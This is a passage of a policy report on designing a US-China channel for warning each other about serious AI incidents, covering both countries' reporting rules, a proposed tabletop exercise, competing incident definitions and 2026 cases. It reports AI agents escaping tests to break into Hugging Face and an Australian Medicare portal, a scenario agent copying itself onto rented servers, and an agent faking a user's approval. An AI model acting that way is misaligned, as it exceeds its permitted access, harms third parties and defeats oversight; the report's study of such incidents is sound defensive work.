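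The guide has little on the dangers that would probably concern the US government most. One of its technical measures is maintaining keyword libraries, which help detect forbidden content but not a model that has copied itself to another server. The newsletter found brief references in the guide to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control.

The CAC's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025, set binding reporting deadlines. The rules add no new basic duties, as Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes, but they specify how quickly companies must act. According to China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, operators must report an incident that affects critical infrastructure within one hour. Central government bodies have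 two hours and other network operators have four. For the most serious incidents, the office that receives the report then has between half an hour and an hour to pass it to the national level.

A company that doesn't yet know the cause or likely course of an incident may first report the basic facts and add the rest within 24 hours. It must submit a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident. Companies face heavier penalties if late or false reports lead to serious harm, but may escape punishment if they took proper precautions and reported on time.

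These deadlines apply only above a threshold. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of an incident involving the personal information of more than a million citizens. The incident must also have harmed networks, systems or data, with bad effects on the country, society or economy, so a near miss doesn't qualify. The rules might not cover a Chinese version of the OpenAI incident in Australia, because the network would belong to a foreign government and nothing in China would have been harmed.

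### The American system

The United States has no single regulator for AI incidents. CAISI can test the leading developers' models but can't order a company to report an incident or withdraw a model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI among the companies that voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their models. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

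The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, contains the main federal instructions on responding to AI incidents. Its central passage, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine in government and business. NIST, including CAISI, leads the work on standards and response frameworks. That work was still at an early stage in May 2026, when NIST planned to present a high-level roadmap at its workshop and ask participants to identify gaps in current guidance.

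The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had earlier addressed a narrower subject, attacks on AI systems. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about such attacks and how CISA will use it. The playbook draws on two tabletop exercises that CISA held with companies and other agencies in 2024. It would be less useful for a malfunction that no attacker caused.

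President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also concentrates on cybersecurity. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives the framework's deadline as 1 August and adds that the order provides for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observed that the order contains nothing on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which the administration had wanted to explore six months earlier. In early November the administration was still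 declining to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). American experts outside government may therefore know little more about it than their Chinese counterparts.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets a more specific duty to report. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. National Law Review lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get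 round safety controls. The California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The statute, as published on CounselStack, requires the developer to report only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, but the state may send them to the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report of anonymised, combined information. If there are enough incidents to combine, these yearly reports could give a track 1.5 group real cases to discuss without anyone having to disclose secrets.

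New York will require reports within 72 hours when its own law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress could still override state rules. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily displace certain state AI laws.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main guidance | TC260 guide for generative AI services | CISA playbook on attacks; NIST guidance in preparation in May 2026 |
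| Who must report | Operator of the affected network | Developer of the frontier model (California) |
| Who receives the report | CAC offices, sector regulators or police | Office of Emergency Services (California) |
| Deadline | 1, 2 or 4 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk (California) |
| Severity | Four levels | One threshold, without levels (California) |
| Final review | Within 30 days of resolving the incident | Developer may amend its report (California) |

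The difference in deadlines could cause trouble in a real incident. Suppose a Chinese cloud company and an American developer notice the same runaway model at the same time. If the incident is serious enough, a provincial office in China should have a report within four hours, while the developer may have two weeks to report to California. Officials in Beijing might then think the US government was concealing an incident it hadn't yet heard about.

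### What they could compare without sensitive data

Severity scales are an easy place to begin. Each side could grade the same dozen invented incidents separately and then explain its grades. They should also clarify the numbering, because Level 1 is the worst in China, while the scale that the White House issued for cyber incidents in 2016 runs from 0 to 5, with 5 the worst. Officials could misjudge the severity of an incident if a message described it only as "Level 1".

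The two sides could also tell each other, by job title rather than name, who is on duty at night, who can approve a message to a foreign government and who can order a company to suspend a model. It may not be clear who has that last power. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has argued that the central government needs explicit legal power to suspend the development or use of extremely dangerous AI, according to AI Safety in China. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international protocols for halting deployment in an emergency. Chinese participants could therefore discuss the subject without seeming to criticise their government.

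Both countries already hold drills. China's emergency plan requires the agencies in charge of each type of emergency to schedule them regularly, and CISA has experience with AI exercises. Organisers could exchange scenarios, timetables and scoring sheets after removing any results and the names of real systems.

Blank review forms contain no secrets either, and comparing them would show a difference in how the two countries treat blame. A Chinese company's 30-day report must cover the allocation of liability as well as causes and lessons. After the most serious emergencies, the national plan makes the findings of the official investigation a basis for holding people responsible. An engineer who expects that will probably write more guardedly than one taking part in a blameless postmortem. A shared form could leave out liability and cover only what happened, what the responders tried and what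 worked. Each government could pursue blame separately under its own law.

### A one-day exercise

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis to test their procedures. Eight people from each country would be enough for a first attempt, since Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue spoke more freely in small groups. Each team should include someone who has worked on a duty desk, an engineer from an AI developer and another from a cloud company. Participants would answer according to their own country's real procedures, but would not discuss actual incidents, software flaws or methods of detection.

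The scenario might involve an AI agent that schedules cargo for ports around the Pacific. After an update, the agent starts renting servers through the ports' payment accounts and installing copies of itself. Nobody knows whether this is a malfunction or an attack, and at first nobody knows which country the underlying model comes from.

| Time in the room | Time in the scenario | Development | Questions for each team |
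|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Hour 0 | A cloud company finds copies of an unknown model on servers rented through a port's account. | Who hears about this first? How serious is it? |
| 10:45 | Hour 5 | Cargo bookings fail at a port in each country. The agent's maker revokes its credentials, but the copies keep running. | Who can have the servers cut off? Would you warn the other government yet? |
| 13:00 | Hour 20 | Engineers recognise an altered version of a model whose weights a company in one of the two countries published months ago. A newspaper blames an intelligence service. | What would you tell the other side? What would you need to hear from it? |
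| 14:15 | Day 3 | The copies have stopped. Engineers can't reproduce the failure. | When can the ports reconnect? Who declares the incident over? |

The teams would work on each development separately for half an hour and then compare answers. A note-taker would record the severity grade each team chose, the office it would contact and how long that would take. "I would have to ask" would be an acceptable answer, as long as the participant could say whom to ask and whether that person can be reached in the middle of the night.

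The two teams would probably start to act differently almost immediately. At Hour 0, the Chinese team would check whether the four-hour deadline applied. The American team might first have to decide whether to call CISA, which deals with attacks, or CAISI, which knows the developers. By Hour 20, the developer's usual remedy would do little because the weights were already public, and both teams would need help from cloud companies.

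From 15:15 the participants would write a short report together. It would list the grades each team gave at the four points and its reasons, the offices each team would have contacted, in order, and every moment when someone did not know what to do next. They could attach a draft of the first message each team would have sent. The report would contain no names and no judgement of either country's technical abilities.

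### Whether documents show actual practice

Comparing written practices might reveal little about what either side actually does, because written commitments on AI safety are a poor guide to behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks have not done so, including all three Chinese signatories they name. China's emergency plan forbids officials to delay, falsify or conceal reports, presumably because some officials do this. Karson and Koh consider domestic incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries, but they would still start building a bilateral channel.

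Recent cases are more informative than manuals, and some are public. When OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 because it was concerned that adversaries could bypass the model's safeguards, according to Asia Society. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials in both countries limited who could use a model, and someone who had read only the TC260 guide and the California statute would not have predicted either decision.

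An exercise can test some things that documents can't, such as whether two officials from the same country name the same office, or how long they take to agree on one sentence. It is still somewhat artificial, because delegations may send researchers in place of duty officers, and the Chinese side has a record of coordinating its positions before meetings. Organisers can limit advance coordination by keeping each development in the scenario secret until the exercise reaches it.

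Each side could also run the same scenario at home beforehand with its real duty staff and bring only the timings to the joint meeting. The other side could not check the timings, but a government that took nine hours to find the right official would know about the problem even if it reported two hours.

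## Deciding which AI incidents the talks cover

Before a duty officer can warn another country about an AI incident, someone has to decide that it deserves a warning. If the term is used in its loosest sense, there are far too many AI incidents to warn about them all. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites two counts. Stanford University's AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems slipping out of control between February and 9 August 2026. Most of the cases in the think tank's count did no real damage. In a typical one, an agent faked a user's approval for one of its actions.

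If the United States and China don't agree on which of these events matter, each will decide alone, and a government that merely has a higher threshold for reporting could seem to be hiding its accidents. A very low threshold would produce so many warnings that the people reading them would soon stop taking them seriously.

Each government also has reason to care who defines an incident. Huxiu's commentator argues that if one side alone decided what counts, the channel would be a rope that side could pull whenever it liked, rather than a telephone line. Chinese officials have not explained Beijing's caution this way, but they often insist on reciprocity, and in September the foreign ministry referred a question about the hotline to other departments.

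The definition doesn't have to be complete before the channel opens. The cyber email address the two countries set up in 2016 handled mostly routine cases, and people could learn what was worth sending from those. A short first version that both sides expect to revise would probably be enough.

### Three ways to draw the line

The closest thing to an official threshold is still Bessent's November description, which EconoTimes paraphrased as a serious incident involving a country's own models. He hasn't publicly defined "serious". According to Huxiu, American press accounts in September were more specific, describing incidents that could seriously threaten national security, such as sabotage by an out-of-control AI system, a link to nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, a leak of technology, or an attack on critical facilities. The text the two governments published contains no such list.

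Officials can agree on a vague formula quickly. It lets them warn about an event that nobody foresaw, but it also lets them stay silent about almost anything.

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offer the most precise definition. It covers a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly, or in which someone misuses or compromises it. The event must also endanger life or property in a way that requires "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, because these need long-term repair rather than an emergency call. They also exclude clearly hostile acts that a government has attributed to a state. Their examples for the channel include a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries, and the theft and uncontrolled spread of a frontier model's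 weights.

The Chinese side has so far offered more questions than definitions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is an October 2026 post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of China's state broadcaster. Its writer had spoken to people in both countries, including someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. The post proposes that the two governments first decide which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how soon and with what information. Its one example of an incident that both governments need to hear about at once is a model that has escaped or gone out of control.

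The post also says a government that fails to report should face some consequence. That goes well beyond Karson and Koh, who want a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. Consequences would make a precise definition much more important, since neither government would accept a penalty for misreading a vague one.

The proposals differ partly because they give the channel different purposes. Karson and Koh mainly want to prevent panic and misunderstanding in an emergency, which calls for a high threshold. Yuyuan Tantian argues that reports are needed to build up a collection of cases, and that nobody can see how the risks are changing without one. For that purpose the threshold should be low, because small failures are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

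### Three cases from 2026

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained private data. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed its models' part in the incident (Fortune, 2026). A month later it published a longer technical account, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised. The agents had also reached the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and a user's account on a service that OpenAI did not name. A security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

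China had a small part in the response. Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the agents.

The Australian case came to light much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency at an inbox for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the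 case in late September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The third case involved a false intelligence report, not an escaped model. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes how the report circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. They called off the operation after officials found that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), a summary of the CNN story by the news agency AFP. One of CNN's sources called the intelligence "entirely false" and said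 that it "almost started a war".

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the American command for the Middle East did not immediately comment. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry claimed not to know of the matter, according to Huxiu. CNN published the story two days before the September talks in New York, and the Huxiu commentary implies from this timing that the story led to the incident channel. The story may have made the talks more urgent, but it can't have been the origin of the idea, because Xiao had proposed communication mechanisms for major AI incidents in an article dated 3 September, two weeks before the story appeared.

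### Testing the definitions

None of the three definitions clearly covers all three cases.

| | Bessent: a "serious incident" involving a country's own models | Karson and Koh: sudden danger that needs an urgent large-scale response | Yuyuan Tantian: a major risk or serious loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably | Borderline | Yes |
| Australian Medicare service | Unclear | No | Probably |
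| Chinese cargo ship | Probably, if the chatbot was American | Probably not, because officials stopped the operation | Unclear |

The Hugging Face case is close to what most people mean by loss of control, yet it may not meet the strictest definition, because it endangered nobody's life and a few companies dealt with it. But on the day it began, nobody could have known that it would stay small. A definition that depends on the scale of the response is hard to apply early, when a warning would be most useful. Karson and Koh could fix this by extending their definition to events that might soon need a large response.

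In the Australian case, the agent had already stopped by the time anyone knew what it had done, so there was no emergency. OpenAI still learned something important about how its agents behave, and another developer would have wanted to know it too. The case also shows that a threshold does not help with incidents nobody has noticed. Even with a perfect definition and a working channel, Washington would have had nothing to send Beijing in June or July unless it had found out some other way.

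The ship incident came closest to causing a conflict between the two countries, and it fits the definitions worst. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, as chatbots often do, and people acted on it. Anyone who thinks of AI incidents mainly as models escaping or disobeying people would miss it. Bessent's wording could include it, but an American official probably wouldn't call Beijing to explain that the United States had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake, because once the danger had passed, the official would have good reason to say nothing.

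The threshold might work better if it were based on what the receiving government would need to do. A government needs to hear quickly if its own country could soon suffer harm from the same system, or if it might mistake the event for an attack. The Hugging Face case would meet this threshold, because nobody could be sure where the agents would go next, and Chinese companies publish many of their models on that site. The Australian case would not justify an urgent warning, though it would suit a routine exchange some weeks later. The ship case would meet the threshold once the crew or the Chinese navy could see American forces approaching.

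This test also has a weakness, because officials must guess what the other side will think. Written examples would help. China's TC260 guide, which grades incidents by factors such as harm to society, would be one starting point, but neither country has a scale that measures the risk of misunderstanding abroad.

Near misses need a separate rule. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs a public monitor that distinguishes incidents from "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. In June 2026 an automated system labelled the launch of unmanned ships off San Diego a hazard on the monitor, according to OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets* (2026). Nothing had gone wrong. The stated reasons were that the ships would operate autonomously in contested waters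 and that the politics were sensitive. If the channel covered hazards in this sense, each government could use it to complain about almost any new weapon or patrol. It would be safer to include only near misses in which a system had failed.

The exclusion of hostile state acts is hard to apply because it can take weeks to work out who was behind an attack. In the first hours, when the two governments most need to talk, a malfunctioning American agent and an American cyberattack might look identical to a Chinese network operator. Karson and Koh want to keep accusations out of the channel, which seems right, since a message that begins with an accusation is unlikely to get a useful reply. A sensible rule would keep an incident in the channel until one government formally attributes it to the other. A dishonest government could then describe its own attack as an accident, but it could do that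 without the rule, and a false explanation would at least give the other side something to check.

Even "theft", which appears on most short lists, could cause an argument. American officials accuse Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. On 8 September, three American agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint report, according to Huxiu. If the talks counted distillation as theft, American officials could raise every such complaint as an incident, and Beijing would probably stop answering. Both governments could accept a definition limited to criminals or other non-state groups copying a model's weights, because either could be a victim.

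### How much else the talks should cover

A definition of incidents would limit what the two governments send through the channel, but participants in the talks could still discuss much more. The proposals differ widely on how much the talks should cover.

Those who favour a short agenda would keep to dangers that both governments already fear, mainly misuse by non-state groups, stolen models and loss of control. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes the best case for a short agenda, though its list is slightly different: AI help with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. It proposes that experts from government agencies exchange methods on each of these, without either side making its adoption of a safety measure conditional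 on the other doing the same.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that extra topics give each side something to bargain over or be suspicious of. If American officials used the talks to press China to restrict open models, Beijing would see an attempt to hold back Chinese companies, which publish almost all of their models. Discussing export controls on chips would have a similar effect. If the talks exclude both subjects, even people who want tighter controls can support them. MacCarthy and Schonander quote one such person, former Biden administration official Chris McGuire, who wants the dialogue to focus narrowly on safety.

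The analyst Paul Triolo had suggested a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought it unrealistic to hope for this. They may have been too cautious, since two months later the governments agreed to an incident channel, though without red lines.

The argument for a longer agenda is that emergency warnings have limits. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI is advancing faster than people are learning to control it, and that research on control needs time above all. In July both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had broken into other organisations' systems. They paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. A company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so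 the report calls for the United States and China at least to discuss slowing down together. If the report is right about the speed of progress, a channel used only to report accidents may one day be used to report one that nobody can contain.

This is a serious argument, but acting on it requires a willing government. On 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress hopes the remark means that a different answer from Beijing could change the American position, but admits it could also mean the opposite. A track 1.5 group could explore the question privately, but making work on the incident channel wait for the result would be risky.

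Chinese proposals are broader in another way. Yuyuan Tantian wants other countries to have a say, arguing that the whole of society will bear the consequences of unsafe models and deepfakes. This fits China's general preference for governing AI through the United Nations. Xiao suggests, more practically, that the effects of AI on children, jobs and education may be the least sensitive subjects, and so the easiest place for the two governments to show goodwill. This is plausible, and it suggests that a broad agenda need not be a difficult one. But an agreement on children's safety would not help anyone decide whether to report an escaped AI agent.

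Even a short agenda should include model evaluation, meaning tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. MacCarthy and Schonander include it, and it would be hard to leave out because both OpenAI incidents happened during internal testing or training. Nobody could discuss them sensibly without asking how the company ran its tests. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face case and take questions. Much of the material is already public, so the briefing need not disclose much more.

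In late August or early September, a post from China's state broadcaster set out what many readers took to be Beijing's conditions for the talks. One was that the two sides distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress would use this distinction as the basis for discussing the pace of development, starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. Those who want only an incident channel also need the distinction, as the trouble over distillation shows.

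The September agreement already provides a way to divide the work, because it sets up the dialogue for risks and benefits in general and the channel for incidents alone. The pace of development and global governance could go to the official dialogue, whose participants will have the authority to make commitments. A track 1.5 group would do better to stay with incidents and the tests that reveal them, because it could finish a list of examples within months but seems very unlikely to finish anything on the pace of AI development.

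### Civilian and military incidents

The cargo ship incident raises the question of whether the talks should cover military incidents at all. There is a good argument that they should, because the worst misunderstandings between the two countries would probably involve their armed forces. Xiao warns that either side could mistake an erroneous warning or a misclassification for deliberate hostility. Military and civilian systems also often use the same technology, so a chatbot that misidentifies a cargo for a military analyst might do the same for a customs officer.

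Karson and Koh would have civilian agencies run the channel. They accept that political shocks can disrupt any line between the two countries, but consider military institutions especially vulnerable. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues and left the defence ministries' telephone link unused. If a military office also handled incidents involving runaway commercial models, a dispute over Taiwan could cut off warnings about them too. Military participants would also bring secrets, which would make everyone more careful about what they say.

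But the same history is a reason to worry about leaving military AI incidents to the defence channels. According to Karson and Koh, a call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice, and an interception at sea could be over by then.

The memorandum on crisis communication that the two armed forces agreed in September to sign might help. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) noted that China's one-page statement gave few details, and the article's account of the memorandum doesn't mention AI. That may not be a defect, because a captain who sees American helicopters approaching needs somebody to stop them, whether a chatbot or a tired analyst made the mistake. A good crisis line between commanders would cover AI errors without special terms for them, provided it was fast enough.

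The division could therefore depend on who has to act. If forces are moving or a weapon has gone off, the warning should go through the defence line, whatever caused the problem. If a company or civilian agency has to contain the system, the warning should go through the AI channel. Some incidents would need both. If a commercial AI agent got into the other country's naval supply network, for example, engineers would have to shut it down, and commanders would have to hear that nobody had ordered an attack. Whoever receives the first message should be able to pass it to the other line without a minister's permission.

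Track 1.5 participants can study military cases even if the channel is never used for them. The Pentagon is unlikely to discuss the real ship with Chinese officials, but a fictional case would raise most of the same questions. The organisers could hide which country's analyst had made the error, as the Brookings–Tsinghua scenarios did, and invite a naval officer from each side to that session only. Each team would say when it would have contacted the other, which communication line it would have used, and whether it would have admitted that an AI system was to blame.

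## Sharing incident information across the border

Neither government has published a route for warnings about AI incidents. In early November, Bessent said he hoped to discuss the incident channel with Chinese officials in Shenzhen, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story on his account of the trip, does not mention the channel. For now, anyone planning for the channel has to infer the route from existing agencies and rules.

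### The path of a warning

The first people to notice an incident often work for the victim, not the AI developer. If an AI agent locks a hospital's records, the staff will know that something is wrong, but probably not that an AI agent did it, let alone whose model it uses. The hospital's managers decide whether to tell the authorities. They check that the problem is real, and their lawyers check whether the hospital must report it. Both checks take longer when the same people are also trying to get the hospital running again.

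If the developer finds the problem, the delay depends heavily on the law. The European Union's code of practice gives signatories 2 to 15 days to report the incident, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). In China, according to the same source, a company that detects illegal content or misuse of its generative AI service must stop it, correct the fault and tell the authorities "promptly", in addition to meeting the cybersecurity deadlines of a few hours.

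Next, a government agency has to work out what the report means. Its technical staff would look for similar reports, ask developers whether they recognise the model, and judge whether the other country is exposed. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* sensibly suggests that officials first grade the harm on a five-level scale. If it falls below the threshold, they then ask whether stopping the spread would still require another country's help. An agent that has made one clinic cancel a morning's appointments could justify a warning if it is also renting servers abroad. Delays at this stage usually come from confusion over who is in charge. An AI attack on American hospitals might concern the FBI, CISA, CAISI and the health department, and each could reasonably wait for another to act.

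A senior official then has to approve a message to a rival government. Intelligence officers check the draft for anything that would reveal how they learned of the incident. Police may ask for time so that suspects don't hear about the investigation, and diplomats will worry about how the message looks. A warning would probably be delayed longest at this stage, because any of these people can hold it up and none of them is penalized for asking for more time. A government could avoid most of this delay by authorizing a duty officer in advance to send a short first message, with fixed contents, without further approval.

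The receiving office checks that the message is genuine, acknowledges it and passes it on. The address matters, as OpenAI's email to an Australian inbox for public tips showed.

A message can reach the right government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after giving Russia advance notice. The notice never reached the Russian radar operators, who took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. In an AI incident, the final recipient might be the night manager of a cloud company or a computer technician in a provincial hospital. That person would need practical details, such as which connection to cut, rather than a diplomatic expression of concern.

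### Two designs from one institute

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published two proposals for such an arrangement. In the first, written after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Karson and Koh argue that the existing communication lines between the two governments are too slow for AI incidents, lack people who understand the technology, have no agreed procedures for AI and tend to fail during political disputes.

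The proposed solution is a small, voluntary communication line, run by civilian agencies, for exchanging technical facts about shared dangers. Accusations against states would go through other channels. Only the two countries would take part, since they lead in advanced AI and a larger group would be harder to coordinate. Neither would gain an advantage over the other by joining. The agencies would exchange routine information between emergencies to keep the line working. Both governments would formally recognise the line, fund it and renew it periodically, and they could widen it later.

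Karson and Koh also propose three tiers, which would determine when each government uses the line and how it works in each case. They draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. For example, one tier could cover routine exchanges, another incidents that are already under control, and a third emergencies. Such tiers would be useful mainly because each could have its own approval rule. A minister might want to see a long analysis of a past failure, but shouldn't have to approve an urgent warning.

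Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead for the United States, with CAISI supplying technical knowledge. The department has experience running a similar nuclear link, and its new Bureau of Emerging Threats is expected to deal with AI models that are good at hacking. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the CAC, or the CAC could lead so that messages reach technical staff at once. The CAC is both a Communist Party body and a state body, and Karson and Koh propose that it take part under its state name.

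In each country, this would pair people who can talk to a foreign government with people who can tell whether a warning makes sense. MacCarthy and Schonander want the same mix of senior officials and technical experts in the wider AI talks. But Bessent's Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team have led those talks, and either might be reluctant to give up the channel. When a warning arrives, having an engineer on duty beside the diplomat matters more than which ministry runs the channel.

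Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that Beijing will demand concessions in return for taking part. They answer that neither side will use the channel as leverage if both fear the same things, and they point out that Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, alarmed people in both countries. This argument is fairly convincing for criminals with a stolen model, who could attack anyone. It is less convincing for a failure inside one company's laboratory, because sending a warning would embarrass the company's own country and mostly benefit the other.

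Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published in September 2026 shortly before the New York talks, sets out the institute's larger proposal. (Karson Elmgren worked on both proposals.) It recommends a standing dialogue with four functions: developing shared definitions, exchanging information on risks and domestic rules, establishing notification procedures, and consulting after an incident to review it. The dialogue is modeled on a maritime safety agreement between the two countries' armed forces. That agreement is still in use; U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) hosted its working group in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May.

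A coordinating group, led by government-appointed representatives, would oversee several subgroups. These would include technical officials, people from industry and cybersecurity specialists, and would cover military and non-military matters. Existing defence channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as an encounter between unmanned ships. Godek and Elmgren would introduce the dialogue in phases. Definitions would be an obvious place to start, because the notification procedures depend on them.

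The two designs fit together reasonably well. The line would carry warnings, and the dialogue would agree on what they should contain and discuss afterwards whether they had helped. A government might cancel the dialogue's meetings in anger, so the line should be able to operate without them. But the review after an incident improves on a communication line alone, because without it the sender might never learn that a warning arrived too late or went to the wrong office.

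*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* is a shorter and less careful plan. It would have governments report an incident within 48 hours if it seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000 or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Two days is far too long for a hospital under attack, and the low financial threshold could fill the channel with minor cases. The plan rightly makes reports confidential and free of penalties. It would also have developers from both countries review the reports together, which their employers might resist.

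*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices that designers of any reporting system have to make, including its purpose, who sends and receives reports, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, and what happens after a report arrives. Karson and Koh's proposal addresses most of these, but offers least on what follows a report, because its channel is only for communication. IAPS has since published a memo, *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*, on how to structure the mechanism that Washington proposed in September.

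### Lessons from nuclear centres and computer emergency teams

The planned channel is closer to the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 than to a nuclear hotline, the comparison ChinaTechNews made. Duty officers in Washington and Moscow, not presidents, use the link between the centers to exchange written messages in set formats at any hour. Under a 1988 agreement, for instance, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and expected landing area.

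Because most of the traffic is routine, the staff get a lot of practice. The link has also worked when relations were bad, as in November 2024, when Russia used it to tell the United States about a missile it was about to fire at Ukraine. The two governments extended the link to cyber incidents in 2013, so there is a precedent for adding a new technology to an existing link. Karson and Koh would also copy the leadership of the American centre, which has a director from the State Department and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI centre could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

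But a missile launch is much easier to describe than an AI incident. The sender knows when the launch will happen, and the receiver can watch it by satellite. A government reporting an escaped AI agent could not have known the timing in advance and may not know what the agent has done. The nuclear centres are therefore a good model for staffing and message formats but a poor one for the content of AI warnings.

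Computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks and software flaws, have more experience with uncertain reports. Most countries have a national team. A team that finds hijacked computers in another country typically sends its counterpart a list of their IP addresses and asks for help cleaning up the computers. The recipient can check the addresses without trusting the sender's motives. Teams also mark messages with a colour to show how widely the recipient may share them, which avoids disputes later.

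CNCERT does this work in China, and CISA does it in the United States. Direct contact between them would get a list of dangerous servers to the right people much faster than notes between ministries. But a technical team can't credibly assure a foreign government that the team's own country is not attacking. An AI channel therefore needs one connection for engineers to stop the damage and another for officials to explain what is happening. The first message should go to both the engineers and the officials.

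### A form for the first message

With a standard form, the duty officer wouldn't have to decide what to include during an incident. Karson and Koh suggest drawing on the OECD's common reporting framework, the AI Incident Database and Georgetown University's classification of AI harms. These are useful sources of terms, but their main purpose is to record incidents for later study. A warning has to be shorter because the sender won't yet know most of the facts.

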